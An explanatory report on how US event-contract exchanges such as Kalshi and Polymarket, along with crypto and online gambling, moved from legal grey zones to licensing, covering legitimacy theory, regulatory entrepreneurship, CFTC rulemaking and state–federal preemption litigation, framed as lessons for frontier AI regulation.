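# How event contracts, crypto exchanges and online gambling won legal status, and what that suggests for frontier AI

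## Grey zones, licences and legitimacy

Event contracts, crypto exchanges and online gambling all attracted large numbers of customers before most governments had decided whether to allow them. Each began where the law was unclear or hostile, and each is now licensed in some places, while other places forbid it or fight it in court. Governments are now writing deployment rules and safety standards for frontier AI, and the three older industries are examples of how firms and regulators have behaved while the rules were unsettled.

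An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) has overseen such contracts since the late 1980s, according to a survey by the American Institute for Boys and Men (2026). The CFTC is the US federal regulator of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the future price of wheat. The best-known exchanges for event contracts are Kalshi and Polymarket. The law firm Cohen Milstein's commentary *A Billion Dollar Question* reports that the CFTC's chairman has put the number of users at 15 million, four times the figure two years earlier.

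A crypto exchange is a company that lets customers buy and sell digital tokens such as bitcoin, and it usually holds their tokens and money. Online gambling covers casino games, poker and betting over the internet. The player and the company are often in different countries, so both countries' laws can apply to the same bet.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which several laws identify by the amount of computation used to train them. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to these models. Unlike early bookmaking websites, these companies faced no ban in most countries and started with few rules written for them.

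### Grey zones, licences and regulators

An activity is in a grey zone when it is neither clearly lawful nor effectively prohibited. This sometimes happens because legislators wrote the law before the product existed. Event contracts raise this problem. A ski resort can buy a weather contract to protect itself against a winter without snow, and few people would call that a bet. But Molly White asks in a newsletter whether public trading on football results is derivatives trading or gambling with a financial veneer.

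Sometimes several authorities could claim jurisdiction, but none clearly has it. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen once relayed a lawyer's advice that bitcoin could count as a currency, a commodity and a security at once, that regulators would fight over it, and that the investor's job was to "sneak through the fight". In other cases the law is clear but nobody enforces it.

A licence is a regulator's permission to carry on an activity under certain conditions, and the regulator can revoke it. A licence from one authority does not settle whether another will allow the activity. If a betting company is based and licensed in Malta but has customers in Germany, the Maltese authority is its home regulator and the German authority is its host regulator, and the two may disagree. Some groups of countries solve this with a passport, which lets a company licensed in one member country serve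 customers in all of them. Other countries apply a point-of-consumption rule, under which the customer's location determines which law and tax apply. In the United States, the federal government and the states have a similar dispute over preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law.

Differences between regulators encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which a business chooses its location or legal form so that lighter rules apply to much the same activity. The Maltese company is an example if it chose Malta because of the rules there. A firm can also use legal form, by writing what is in substance a bet as a financial contract.

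### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is general acceptance that an activity is proper. A licence is one source of it, but the public can reject a licensed firm and accept an unlicensed one. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) distinguishes three kinds by what the acceptance rests on. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. A New Yorker in an outer borough who can never find a taxi accepts the ride-hailing company Uber because the car comes. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the activity is right. Motorists who won't buy Exxon's petrol because of the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill are withholding it. Cognitive legitimacy rests on familiarity, when people understand something and take it for granted. IBM had it in the 1960s, when a buyer who chose another make had to explain why.

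*Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a review of the research since Suchman, includes the oil and IBM examples and a more telling one for the gambling trade. Many people who happily buy state lottery tickets would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. Something other than self-interest keeps them away, and the state's approval is surely part of it. This gives a firm in a grey zone a commercial reason to want a licence, apart from the fear of prosecution.

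Deephouse and colleagues also distinguish four states of organisational legitimacy: accepted, proper, debated and illegitimate. Customers who never think about a food company treat it as accepted, while an inspector who has just checked and passed it judges it proper. After a listeria outbreak the company's legitimacy is debated, and if society concludes that it should close or change radically, it is illegitimate. Deephouse and colleagues expect debate to be temporary, because people tend to judge organisations either legitimate or illegitimate. Siraz et al. (2022) complain in *Theorizing the Grey Area between Legitimacy and Illegitimacy* that scholars have mostly treated legitimacy as a yes-or-no question and neglected the states in between.

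The Trump administration has embraced event contracts, and the president's family has a financial stake in the industry, yet states have kept litigating, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Regulatory Path for Prediction Markets Not Slowing Courts* (2026). A week later, the Bloomberg editorial *Chaotic Prediction Markets Need to Be Reined In* (2026) called the industry's self-description an artifice and urged Congress to act. Public acceptance can evidently lag behind federal permission.

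### Regulatory entrepreneurship

Some firms plan from the start to get the law changed. The law professors Pollman and Barry (2017) named this practice in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, defining it as entering a business whose plan depends, to a significant degree, on legal change. Corporate lobbying is much older, but most of it protected businesses that were already legal, as when American carmakers lobbied against fuel-efficiency standards for decades.

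Barry and Pollman (2016) acknowledge in their longer draft that the definition is not precise. How much of the business plan must depend on legal change is a matter of degree. The definition applies to a line of business, not a whole company. Google's self-driving cars needed new law, for example, but its search engine did not. A firm can also get the change it wants informally, if a regulator credibly promises not to enforce a rule that stays on the books.

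A footnote in the draft distinguishes regulatory entrepreneurship from arbitrage. In arbitrage, the parties change a transaction's form but not its substance to get better treatment under existing rules. A regulatory entrepreneur takes on legal uncertainty and tries to resolve it in the firm's favour. The distinction matters most when one firm does both. A company that labels its bets as derivatives is practising arbitrage. When it goes to court or to Congress to get that label legally recognised, it becomes a regulatory entrepreneur, and the result also binds the rest of the market.

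Barry and Pollman describe three tactics beyond ordinary lobbying. The first is to start trading in a legal grey area, or in breach of the law, and ask forgiveness later. Firms can create the grey area themselves by arguing that the officials who drafted a broad prohibition cannot have had in mind a business that did not yet exist. The second is to grow fast enough to become "too big to ban" before regulators act, if necessary by selling below cost, as Uber did with its fares and the fantasy-sports companies DraftKings and FanDuel did with their prize money. The third is to turn customers into a political force through petitions and messages to officials.

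These tactics suit some businesses much better than others. The business has to add users quickly and cheaply, as a software company can but an advertising agency cannot. It needs frequent contact with those users, and it helps to know where they live, since legislators listen to their constituents. It also needs both wealthy and sympathetic users. Research on American policy suggests that laws change most readily when high earners want the change, but a campaign works better when it features someone sympathetic, such as a driver who was behind on the mortgage.

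The kind of law a firm faces matters as much as its business. A firm can treat fines as a running cost, but the threat of prison deters executives. Running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony in some American states, and Barry and Pollman report that this made mobile-payment companies more cautious. State and local law is easier to change than national law, partly because campaigns cost less. Two months before New York's 2013 mayoral election, the candidates had together raised about $35 million, whereas spending on the 2012 federal elections came to about $7 billion. A firm that works state by state can also choose where to begin, wait out a hostile governor and carry on after losing in one state. Large numbers of users influence legislators more than they influence judges with life tenure.

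Barry and Pollman think the result can be good for people other than the firm. Taxi licensing concentrated its benefits on licence owners and spread its costs thinly over passengers, who had little reason to organise until a company did it for them. But popular support is weak evidence that a legal change is wise where people may fail to look after their own interests, as with gambling addiction. Firms that win a legal change may also keep competitors from benefiting from it. Tesla fought state laws that barred carmakers from selling directly to the public, and the exemption it obtained in New Jersey covered only makers of zero-emission cars that already had a state licence before 2014, which in practice meant Tesla.

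### Uber in New York, 2015

By the summer of 2015, Uber had added almost 12,000 cars to New York's streets in four years. The city had about 13,000 taxi medallions, the permits yellow cabs need, and had issued only about a thousand more in the previous seventy-five years. Mayor Bill de Blasio backed a bill that would have capped Uber's growth at 1 per cent during a yearlong study of its effects.

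Uber offered free rides to passengers who would join a protest at City Hall. It added a "de Blasio" button to its app, which showed a 25-minute wait for every car and then led to a petition. City Hall received more than 20,000 e-mails in five days. In television advertisements, drivers said the work had rescued their finances and accused the mayor of putting taxi-industry donors ahead of jobs. Governor Andrew Cuomo, the city's comptroller, Scott Stringer, and several film and television actors sided with Uber, according to Brooklyn Magazine's *Uber Won The Battle For New York—for Now* (2015).

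On 22 July, the day before the council's vote, the city settled with Uber. It agreed to a four-month study with no cap while the study ran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New York City strikes Uber deal* (2015).

So Uber won by stopping a change to the law. It is hard to say how much the button and the e-mails contributed. Stringer's stated objection, that a cap made no sense before anyone had studied congestion, was an ordinary policy argument that he could have made without public pressure. The conditions were also close to ideal for Uber: a local rule, an elected council and customers who already had the company's app. Barry and Pollman wrote that Uber had won "at least for the time being", and in August 2018 the council did pass a cap, a one-year freeze on new licences for most such cars.

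### Five steps, and the cases that failed

A business that moves from a grey zone to a licence can pass through five steps, though not always in order, and withdrawal can happen at any point.

| Step | What happens | What to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A firm serves customers where the law is unclear, divided or unenforced | Which gap it used and what penalty it risked |
| First permission | A regulator grants a licence, or a court or a settlement clears the way | Why this authority went first, and on what conditions |
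| Spread | Other places copy the permission, recognise it or have to accept it | Whether they chose to, or feared losing tax and customers |
| Consolidation | The cost of compliance drives some firms out, and the rest defend the rules | Who remains, and who can still enter |
| Withdrawal | An authority refuses, suspends or revokes permission | What prompted it, and what became of customers |

These steps could be misleading because they come from three industries that largely succeeded, which is why they attract study. A tactic that every winner used may be just as common among losers. Suppose a hundred firms enter grey zones. Eighty race to grow before regulators act, and eight of them get licences. The other twenty wait for permission, and two of them get licences. Someone who studies only the ten winners will find that eight grew fast and may credit fast growth, although the success rate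 was one in ten for both groups.

So the count has to include the failures. Napster, a service for sharing music files, had millions of users when the record companies sued it for copyright infringement. The lawsuit brought it publicity and more users, but these did not help it in federal court, and it went bankrupt. Aereo, which streamed broadcast television over the internet, lost in the Supreme Court in 2014. It lobbied Congress and the communications regulator before and after the ruling, and also went bankrupt. Intrade, a Dublin exchange for event contracts, closed in 2013, months after the CFTC sued it.

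Barry and Pollman observe that many of the best-known failures, such as Napster and Aereo, were fighting national laws in federal courts. They admit exceptions, including the makers of video recorders, who won in the Supreme Court in 1984. Kalshi is a newer exception. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don't Predict (and Those Who Do)*, it sued the CFTC for refusing to allow contracts on elections and won in a federal district court, and the agency dropped its appeal shortly after a change of administration. The number of failures also depends on whether one counts firms or industries, since Intrade disappeared but event contracts, such as Kalshi's, did not.

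The lesson about federal courts may partly reflect selection bias. Most start-ups fail, but venture-backed ones rarely go through formal bankruptcy, as Pollman explained in The Regulatory Review's interview *On Startups and Regulatory Entrepreneurship*. Many are sold cheaply or wind up quietly. Supreme Court losses are well known, but a firm that gave up after a warning letter from a state regulator, or took legal advice and never launched, may leave no public record.

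## How event contracts became federally regulated derivatives

Kalshi takes orders on football results from people in states where a bookmaker would need a gambling licence, including some where no bookmaker could get one. It argues that it sells derivatives and that Congress put derivatives under the CFTC.

Changing the legal category in this way barely changes the product. US derivatives law gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures and swaps that trade on a designated contract market, an exchange the CFTC has licensed. A future is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a fixed date. Congress defined swaps in 2010, after the financial crisis, to include any payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Nearly all events that people would pay to trade on have such a consequence. A firm that wants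 to avoid gambling law therefore has to get its exchange licensed and its contracts accepted as swaps or futures.

Commodity trading went through a similar change earlier. States tried for decades to apply their gambling laws to derivatives trading, as the CFTC recounts in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the rule it proposed in June. Congress created the agency in 1974 to replace that patchwork with one national system.

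### A contract at 60 cents

Suppose an exchange lists a contract that pays $1 if the home team wins on Sunday. Ann thinks the team will win and buys "yes" at 60 cents. Ben disagrees and buys "no" at 40 cents. Together they have put up the dollar, and a clearing house holds it until the game ends.

| | Home team wins | Home team does not win |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, who paid 60 cents for "yes" | receives $1, gains 40 cents | receives nothing, loses 60 cents |
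| Ben, who paid 40 cents for "no" | receives nothing, loses 40 cents | receives $1, gains 60 cents |
| The exchange | keeps its fee | keeps its fee |

Ann breaks even, before fees, if the team wins 60 per cent of the time, which is why newspapers quote such prices as probabilities. She can also sell before the game. If the other side's quarterback is injured on Friday and the price rises to 75 cents, she can sell for a profit of 15 cents.

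For Ann, an event contract is much like staking $60 with a bookmaker to win $40. The difference is that a bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of every bet. For this game it might pay $1.60 for each dollar staked on the home team and $2.40 for each dollar on the visitors, so Ann's $60 would win her $36 instead of $40. If customers stake $62.50 on the home team and $41.67 on the visitors, the bookmaker pays out $100 whoever wins and keeps $4.17. If too much money is staked on one side, it can lose heavily, so it moves the odds, and it may turn away customers who win too often.

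An exchange matches Ann with Ben and charges a fee that is the same whoever wins. Kalshi's standard fee per contract in 2025 was 0.07 × price × (1 − price), with the price in dollars, so the fee on a hundred contracts at 60 cents was $1.68.

The CFTC emphasizes this difference. It says that buyers and sellers set the price of an event contract, so the price carries information, whereas a gambling company typically controls its own odds. That is true, but professional trading firms, including an affiliate of Kalshi, often take the other side of customers' trades. Betfair, a British exchange, has matched its customers with one another since 2000 under a gambling licence. An exchange that matches customers can therefore be classed as either a gambling business or a derivatives market, and the choice is a legal one.

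### Tolerated experiments

CFTC staff allowed the first modern American event contracts to trade without a licence. In 1992 they sent the University of Iowa a no-action letter, a promise not to recommend enforcement if the recipient keeps to certain terms. The university's business school ran the Iowa Electronic Markets for teaching and research, and these included contracts on elections. A fuller letter in 1993 capped the number of traders and the amount each could risk, and $500 became the familiar limit.

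PredictIt got a similar letter in 2014. Victoria University of Wellington, in New Zealand, ran it as a non-profit research project on politics and economic indicators, and a trader could put up to $850 into a contract. The staff who issue such letters can also withdraw them, as they did with PredictIt's in 2022. Its users and others sued, and a federal appeals court stopped the market's closure. In July 2025 the staff issued an amended letter that let an American non-profit take over the market.

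In 2004, between the two letters, the CFTC licensed its first exchange for event contracts, HedgeStreet, which later became Nadex. The agency was less sure how to treat the contracts themselves. In 2008 it asked the public what interest they served when people traded them for information rather than to manage commercial risk. It received 31 comments and took no further action at the time.

### Self-certification and the rule on "gaming"

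Until 2000 an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for each new contract. It had to show that the contract was not contrary to the public interest, which the agency took to require some economic purpose, such as helping businesses protect themselves against price changes. That year Congress repealed the test and introduced self-certification. An exchange now checks for itself that a contract complies with the law, certifies this in writing to the CFTC, and can open trading on the next business day. The CFTC can still intervene, for instance by starting proceedings over a false certification, but if it does nothing the contract trades.

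The CFTC argues that little was lost, since it had never used the economic-purpose test to prohibit a contract. That argument accounts for refusals but not for contracts that exchanges never submitted because they expected them to fail the test. Those contracts would not appear in the agency's files.

In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on the box-office receipts of *Takers* and *The Expendables*, finding that studios could use the *Takers* contracts to offset losses. Studios had objected, and a month later Congress removed box-office receipts from the legal definition of a commodity in the Dodd-Frank Act, its main legislative response to the financial crisis. Onions are the only other good that Congress has excluded in this way.

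The same act contained what lawyers call the special rule, under which the CFTC "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, activity unlawful under any federal or state law, or a similar activity that the agency has identified by regulation. Congress did not define "gaming". The only recorded debate is a short Senate exchange in which Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said that contracts on the Super Bowl, the Kentucky Derby or the Masters golf tournament "would be used solely for gambling".

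That looks decisive against sports contracts, and their opponents treat it as such. The CFTC now reads it as showing that Congress knew such contracts were possible and chose to give the agency discretion instead of banning them. The statute's "may" supports this reading. The agency's own 2011 regulation supports it less well, since under it an exchange "shall not list" a contract involving gaming. Lincoln has since changed her position too. In April 2026, writing from the Lincoln Policy Group, she told the CFTC that the Super Bowl had "strong commercial value" because of its effect on advertising, clothing sales and hotels.

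### Refusals, 2012 to 2021

In December 2011 Nadex certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress and on who would win the presidency. The CFTC opened a 90-day review and prohibited the contracts in April 2012. It equated gaming with gambling, reasoned that an election's economic effects were too unpredictable to hedge against, and worried about the integrity of the vote. Nadex kept its licence and continued to offer other contracts.

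Intrade had no American licence. In November 2012 the CFTC sued it for selling options to American customers outside a registered exchange, in breach of a settlement its parent had signed in 2005. Intrade told its American customers to close their accounts, and within four months it had shut down entirely. It blamed financial irregularities, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

The agency was far from accepting sports contracts in December 2020, when ErisX, a licensed exchange, certified contracts on National Football League games. Only businesses with a commercial stake in the games could trade them, such as licensed sportsbooks wanting to offset lopsided bets, so they were about as close to ordinary hedging as football contracts can get. ErisX withdrew them one day before the review period ended, and a commissioner later disclosed that staff had drafted an order to prohibit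 them.

### Kalshi wins on elections and moves to sport

Kalshi asked the CFTC for permission before it opened. The agency designated it as a contract market in November 2020, and trading began the following summer. In June 2023 Kalshi certified contracts on which party would control Congress, much as Nadex had done. The CFTC prohibited them that September for reasons similar to those it gave in the Nadex case. It held that gaming included staking money on the outcome of other people's contests, and added that betting on elections was illegal in many states.

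Nadex had accepted the CFTC's refusal of its contracts, but Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Kalshi's contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, and set aside the CFTC's order. Because the contracts fell outside the special rule's list, Cobb did not decide whether they were in the public interest. The CFTC appealed, failed to keep the contracts off the market in the meantime, and dropped the appeal in May 2025.

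In that case Kalshi had argued that "gaming" meant games, such as sporting events, and not elections. In early 2025 it began listing contracts on sporting events through self-certification, which required no federal approval. Nadex, by then owned by the crypto exchange Crypto.com, had listed Super Bowl contracts a few weeks before. The CFTC asked Nadex to suspend them during a review, but Nadex kept trading them and the CFTC issued no order.

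The statute had not changed since 2010, when Lincoln gave Super Bowl contracts as her example of what the agency should stop. But officials had become less willing to use their power, and under self-certification exchanges could list contracts unless officials acted. The CFTC, which might have blocked one contract at the start, now faced an industry. Volume on CFTC-registered prediction markets passed $25 billion in 2025, and the agency reported a significant rise in the number of event contracts and the range of events they covered.

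### Polymarket's route

Polymarket opened in 2020 with no licence and let Americans trade event contracts in cryptocurrency. In January 2022 it settled with the CFTC, paid $1.4 million and agreed to shut down the markets that broke the rules. It then closed its site to American customers and carried on offshore, where it drew more than $3 billion of trading on the 2024 presidential election. A week after the vote, federal agents searched its founder's home on suspicion that Americans were still using the site.

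By July 2025 the Justice Department and the CFTC had closed their investigations of Polymarket. That month Polymarket bought QCEX, a small exchange that the CFTC had designated days earlier, for $112 million. In November the CFTC amended the exchange's designation so that Americans could trade there through brokers.

Kalshi spent years getting its contracts accepted and had to go to court, while Polymarket built its customer base first and bought the licence afterwards. Polymarket's penalty was trivial compared with what it gained. In October 2025 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange agreed to invest up to $2 billion in the company. But this doesn't show that Polymarket's strategy was better, since Intrade also served Americans from abroad without a licence and did not survive. Polymarket had richer backers, and it returned to the US market under an administration that liked its product.

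### The 2026 rules

In June 2024, under the previous administration, the CFTC tried again at prohibition, proposing to class contracts on elections, games and awards as gaming and bar them all. It withdrew the proposal in February 2026 and committed to starting afresh if it returned to the subject (CFTC, 2026). Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* describes how, in the same month, staff withdrew a warning to exchanges about the legal risk of sports contracts, and the agency told a federal appeals court that it had exclusive jurisdiction. By then, states were fighting the exchanges in several courts.

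On 25 September 2026 one of those courts, the federal appeals court for Ohio and Tennessee (the Sixth Circuit), held in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026) that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps.

Two weeks later the CFTC published two texts on the definition of a swap. The first, reprinted in Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Seeks Public Comment On Notice Of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), is a proposal to add certain event contracts to the definition. It covers sports contracts, though the agency notes that some event contracts may be futures instead. The second text excludes casino games and sportsbook wagers from the definition. It is an interim final rule, which binds before the agency has dealt with comments, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Tupikova (2026) in *CFTC Swap Carve-Out for Licensed Sportsbooks Takes Effect*.

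The exclusion solves a problem that the industry's argument creates. If any payment that turns on an event with economic consequences is a swap, then an ordinary bet on the Super Bowl is a swap too. Dodd-Frank requires the general public to trade swaps on a designated contract market, so every sportsbook in the country would be breaking federal law. The CFTC avoids this result by looking at the seller and the market. The Stochastic Parrot's *Two CFTC Swap Rules* (2026), an AI-written review of the text, lists among the conditions that the operator hold a state or tribal licence and that customers neither negotiate the product individually nor trade it on a market with many buyers and sellers. Ann's $60 on the home team is therefore a wager at a sportsbook and a swap on Kalshi. The distinction has some logic, but it depends on how the trade happens and hardly at all on what she is doing or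 why.

This matters mostly for sports. According to the proposal, sports contracts make up about $1.2 billion of the roughly $1.5 billion in monthly event-contract volume, while politics accounts for $11 million and weather, the textbook case of hedging, for $4 million.

On 23 November the agency followed with a rule on data reporting. It covers certain fully collateralised contracts, like Ann and Ben's, in which both sides have already paid in all they could lose (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). From 29 January 2027 exchanges will report on these contracts under the system used for futures and will have to collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026).

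### Which sports contracts pass

The final public-interest rule came on 4 December. The CFTC's announcement, which Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) summarises, gave no detail of the rule's provisions. The rule has the same title as the June proposal and also amends the 2011 regulation and adds an appendix. This section describes the distinctions the CFTC proposed in June, and the final text may have changed some of them.

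The proposal finally defined "gaming". The trade publication InGame describes the definition as covering events that exist only because of their rules, in which the players act as they do because they are playing and one of them wins. Football qualifies, but an awards ceremony does not. The definition reversed the position of the agency's own lawyer, who had told an appeals court that gaming meant casino-type games and that sports contracts did not involve it.

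Classifying sports contracts as gaming did not by itself ban them, because the CFTC would still have to find a contract contrary to the public interest. It proposed to consider whether the price provides useful information, how easily someone could rig the outcome, and whether the exchange can police the trading.

Under the CFTC's proposal, contracts on who wins a game are generally acceptable. The CFTC adopted no ban on sports contracts and cited Lincoln's letter on the Super Bowl with approval, and InGame expected virtually all existing contracts to survive. Contracts whose outcome a single person can decide are suspect. Cross, in *CFTC Prediction Markets Rule Defines Gaming*, expected the proposal to block contracts on injuries and "micro-bets" on small moments within a game, such as the next pitch. The concern is practical, since federal prosecutors charged two Cleveland baseball pitchers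 in November 2025 with throwing particular pitches to order for gamblers. Contracts on games of pure chance, such as roulette, are also unlikely to be allowed.

CME Group, which runs the largest American futures exchanges and also takes part in prediction markets, thought the agency was working on the wrong problem. According to InGame, CME complained in its comment letter that exchanges had already listed thousands of contracts without adequate legal analysis, and that some of those contracts might not be swaps.

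Self-certification also limits the effect of the new factors. The CFTC reads the statute as letting it judge a contract only after an exchange has submitted it. During the review, the agency can ask the exchange to stop trading but cannot require it. The CFTC acknowledged in June that some contracts would therefore trade for a time before it found them contrary to the public interest. When that happens, holders' positions will be closed out.

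## The conflict between state gambling law and federal derivatives law

In March 2025 gambling regulators in Nevada and New Jersey demanded that Kalshi stop offering sports contracts to people in their states. Kalshi had no betting licence from either state, but the CFTC had designated it as a contract market. It sued in federal court in both states, arguing that this federal designation left state regulators with no authority over its contracts.

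Getting one permission usually doesn't remove the need for others. A restaurant with a state liquor licence, for example, must still pass the city's fire inspection. The Constitution makes federal law supreme where it conflicts with state law, so a federal licence can protect its holder from the states, but only if Congress meant it to. Kalshi asked the judges to find that Congress did. It also asked for preliminary injunctions, which would stop state officials from enforcing their gambling laws against it until the courts decided. It won both injunctions in April 2025.

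Sport accounted for more than 90 per cent of Kalshi's trades in 2025 and 95 per cent of its revenue, according to the Ninth Circuit's *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026). Kalshi advertised itself as "the first app for legal sports betting in all 50 states" while its lawyers argued that it was not a sports betting platform.

### Express, field and conflict preemption

The dispute is over a sentence in the Commodity Exchange Act that gives the CFTC "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps and futures on its designated markets. The same sentence preserves the powers of state regulators "except as hereinabove provided". Federal law can displace state law in three ways, and Kalshi has argued all three.

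Express preemption means that Congress stated in the statute that federal law displaces state law. Whether it did so here is open to dispute, because "exclusive jurisdiction" could mean that state law does not apply on a federally regulated exchange, or only that no other agency may regulate derivatives there.

Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough that it leaves no room for state law. For example, states cannot run their own registration schemes for foreign nationals, even if those schemes copy the federal rules. The outcome depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the field.

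Conflict preemption applies when it is impossible to obey both state and federal law, or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Kalshi would have a hard time showing impossibility, because an exchange can obey both laws by not offering football contracts in Nevada, unless federal law requires it to serve every state alike. The obstacle argument is more promising. Proposals to override state AI laws rely on the same doctrine.

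### Whether a sports contract is a swap

To count as a swap, an event contract must depend on an event "associated with" a potential economic consequence. Judge Porter, writing for the majority in the Third Circuit's *KalshiEX LLC v. Flaherty* (2026), thought these words plainly covered sports, because the result of a game can affect sponsors, advertisers, television networks, the teams and whole towns. New Jersey argued that the result had to be "joined or connected" with a financial instrument or measure, but Porter found no such requirement in the text. Even the dissenting judge agreed that on a plain reading the sports contracts fit comfortably within the definition.

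New Jersey and the dissenting judge objected that a definition this broad would cover bingo and ping-pong. Porter called such cases far-fetched, and noted that Congress had let the CFTC and the securities regulator "further define" swaps, as they did in 2012 to exclude certain consumer transactions. The worry was more realistic than he allowed, because in October 2026 the CFTC had to exclude ordinary sportsbook wagers by rule. But the rule also shows that the remedy he described can work.

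The Ninth Circuit took the objection as a reason to read the definition of a swap narrowly, and held that Kalshi's sports contracts were bets, not swaps. As the law firm Proskauer explains the ruling, the Super Bowl is an event, but who wins it, or by how much, is only an outcome. The definition would have no limit if it covered every outcome with some conceivable financial effect.

The distinction between an event and its outcome makes some sense, since a hotel near the stadium fills up for the Super Bowl whoever wins. But a company that sells the winning team's shirts has a financial stake in the result, and "the home team's victory" describes an occurrence as naturally as "the Super Bowl" does. The distinction would also seem to apply to contracts on who wins an election, since an election takes place whatever the result. The judges did not settle that question and sent Kalshi's election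 contracts back to the district court.

They also ruled against Kalshi because, in their view, the CFTC's 2011 regulation on gaming made Kalshi's self-certification unlawful. This is awkward for Kalshi, which had told the court in its election case that "gaming" meant games. Porter, by contrast, had concluded from the same history that the contracts were presumptively approved, because Kalshi had certified them and the CFTC had chosen not to act against them.

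Judge Lee agreed with the result in the Nevada case but was less sure about the statute, because under the special rule the CFTC "may" prohibit gaming contracts but need not. According to the law firm Katten, Lee thought the provision could mean that some unique sports events can be part of a swap. Lee saw no need to decide this while the 2011 regulation stood. The CFTC's December rule amends that regulation, so this part of the ruling may not last.

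### Whether state gambling law gives way

Even if a sports contract is a swap, New Jersey could still argue that it was enforcing an ordinary gambling law in an area that states have regulated for generations, and that Congress would have mentioned gambling if it had meant to take that power from them. The dissenting judge in the New Jersey case relied on the presumption that Congress does not displace state law in areas the states have traditionally occupied.

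The majority responded by defining the field more narrowly, which Porter took to be trading on designated contract markets rather than gambling in general. The federal government has regulated those markets for about a century, and other appeals courts had already held that the Act displaces state regulation of futures trading. Porter added that the states' tradition covers gambling within their own borders, citing a 2025 Sixth Circuit decision. He also found an obstacle conflict, because Congress created the CFTC to end a patchwork of state rules and New Jersey's ban would bring it back.

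Judge Robert Shelby, who heard Kalshi's case against Utah, took a different view of the CFTC's purpose. According to KUER's *Kalshi is not immune to Utah’s ban on gambling, rules federal judge* (2026), he wrote that state gambling laws do not prevent the agency from policing manipulation, protecting traders or promoting innovation in derivatives markets.

The two arguments rest partly on different purposes of the Act. Any state ban interferes with a single national market, but a ban on one kind of contract in one state hardly affects whether trading is honest and stable. Congress wanted both, and in 1974 it had no reason to consider how these goals would apply to contracts on football.

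| Court | Is a sports contract a swap? | Does federal law displace state gambling law? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third Circuit, 6 April 2026 | Yes | Yes, by field and conflict preemption | Two to one for Kalshi; New Jersey still cannot enforce its law |
| Ninth Circuit, 28 August 2026 | No | Not here, though it would for true swaps | Nevada can enforce its law on sports contracts |
| Sixth Circuit, 25 September 2026 | Kalshi has not shown it | No, even if the contracts are swaps | Ohio can enforce its law; Tennessee is free of an injunction that Kalshi had won |

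The two courts that ruled for the states disagree about how much it matters whether Kalshi's contracts are swaps. In the Nevada case, the judges accepted that the Act expressly bars states from regulating swaps on designated markets, so Kalshi lost on that point only because its contracts were not swaps. In the Ohio and Tennessee cases, Judge Gibbons wrote that Kalshi would lose even if they were. The CFTC has now proposed to include sports contracts in the definition of a swap. If it does and courts accept the change, Kalshi will have a strong argument in Nevada and the eight other western states under the same appeals court, but Judge Gibbons's alternative ruling would still block it in Ohio and Tennessee.

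Courts may not accept the change. The judges in the Nevada case held that courts decide what a swap is. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, and Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts* lists how much weight the CFTC's views carry as an open question. But the CFTC has a better claim than most agencies to have its reading followed, because Congress expressly gave it power to refine the definition of a swap.

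All three appeals concerned preliminary injunctions, so none of the rulings is a final judgment. In the Third Circuit, Kalshi only had to show a "reasonable" chance of success, which can be 50 percent or less. Porter's language on swaps was firmer than that standard required, but the ruling, Kalshi's only win in an appeals court, still decided only that Kalshi had a reasonable chance of success.

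Trial judges have split too. In early August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted rulings against Kalshi in Maryland, Nevada, Ohio, New York and Wisconsin, and for it in New Jersey, Tennessee, Arizona and Minnesota. A federal judge in Connecticut ruled against the company days later (Dawson, 2026), and in September Kalshi lost its Tennessee win on appeal. In Nevada, Judge Andrew Gordon changed his position. He gave Kalshi an injunction in April 2025, refused one to Crypto.com that October and later dissolved Kalshi's.

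### Criminal charges in Arizona and Utah

On 17 March 2026 Arizona became the first state to prosecute a CFTC-registered prediction market (Morgan Lewis, *Arizona Files First Criminal Charges Against a Prediction Market*, 2026). Its attorney general, Kris Mayes, filed 20 counts against two Kalshi companies for unlicensed gambling and for taking bets on elections. The CFTC and the Justice Department went to federal court, where a judge temporarily halted the prosecution and then, on 5 May, granted a preliminary injunction. According to Law360 (2026), it was the first injunction the federal government itself had won in these disputes. But Arizona is under the same appeals court as Nevada, so the August ruling weakened the injunction's legal basis.

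Utah, whose constitution prohibits gambling, went further. Kalshi had sued the state in February and lost in August, when Shelby granted summary judgment, which ended the case in that court. Two appeals judges then declined to protect the company during its appeal, which is now before the Tenth Circuit. In October the state's attorney general, Derek Brown, sued Kalshi. The CFTC sued Utah on 27 October to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company. The next day Brown brought 14 criminal charges against Kalshi and its founders, Tarek Mansour and Luana Lopes Lara. Offering online gambling to anyone in Utah is a felony, according to the attorney general.

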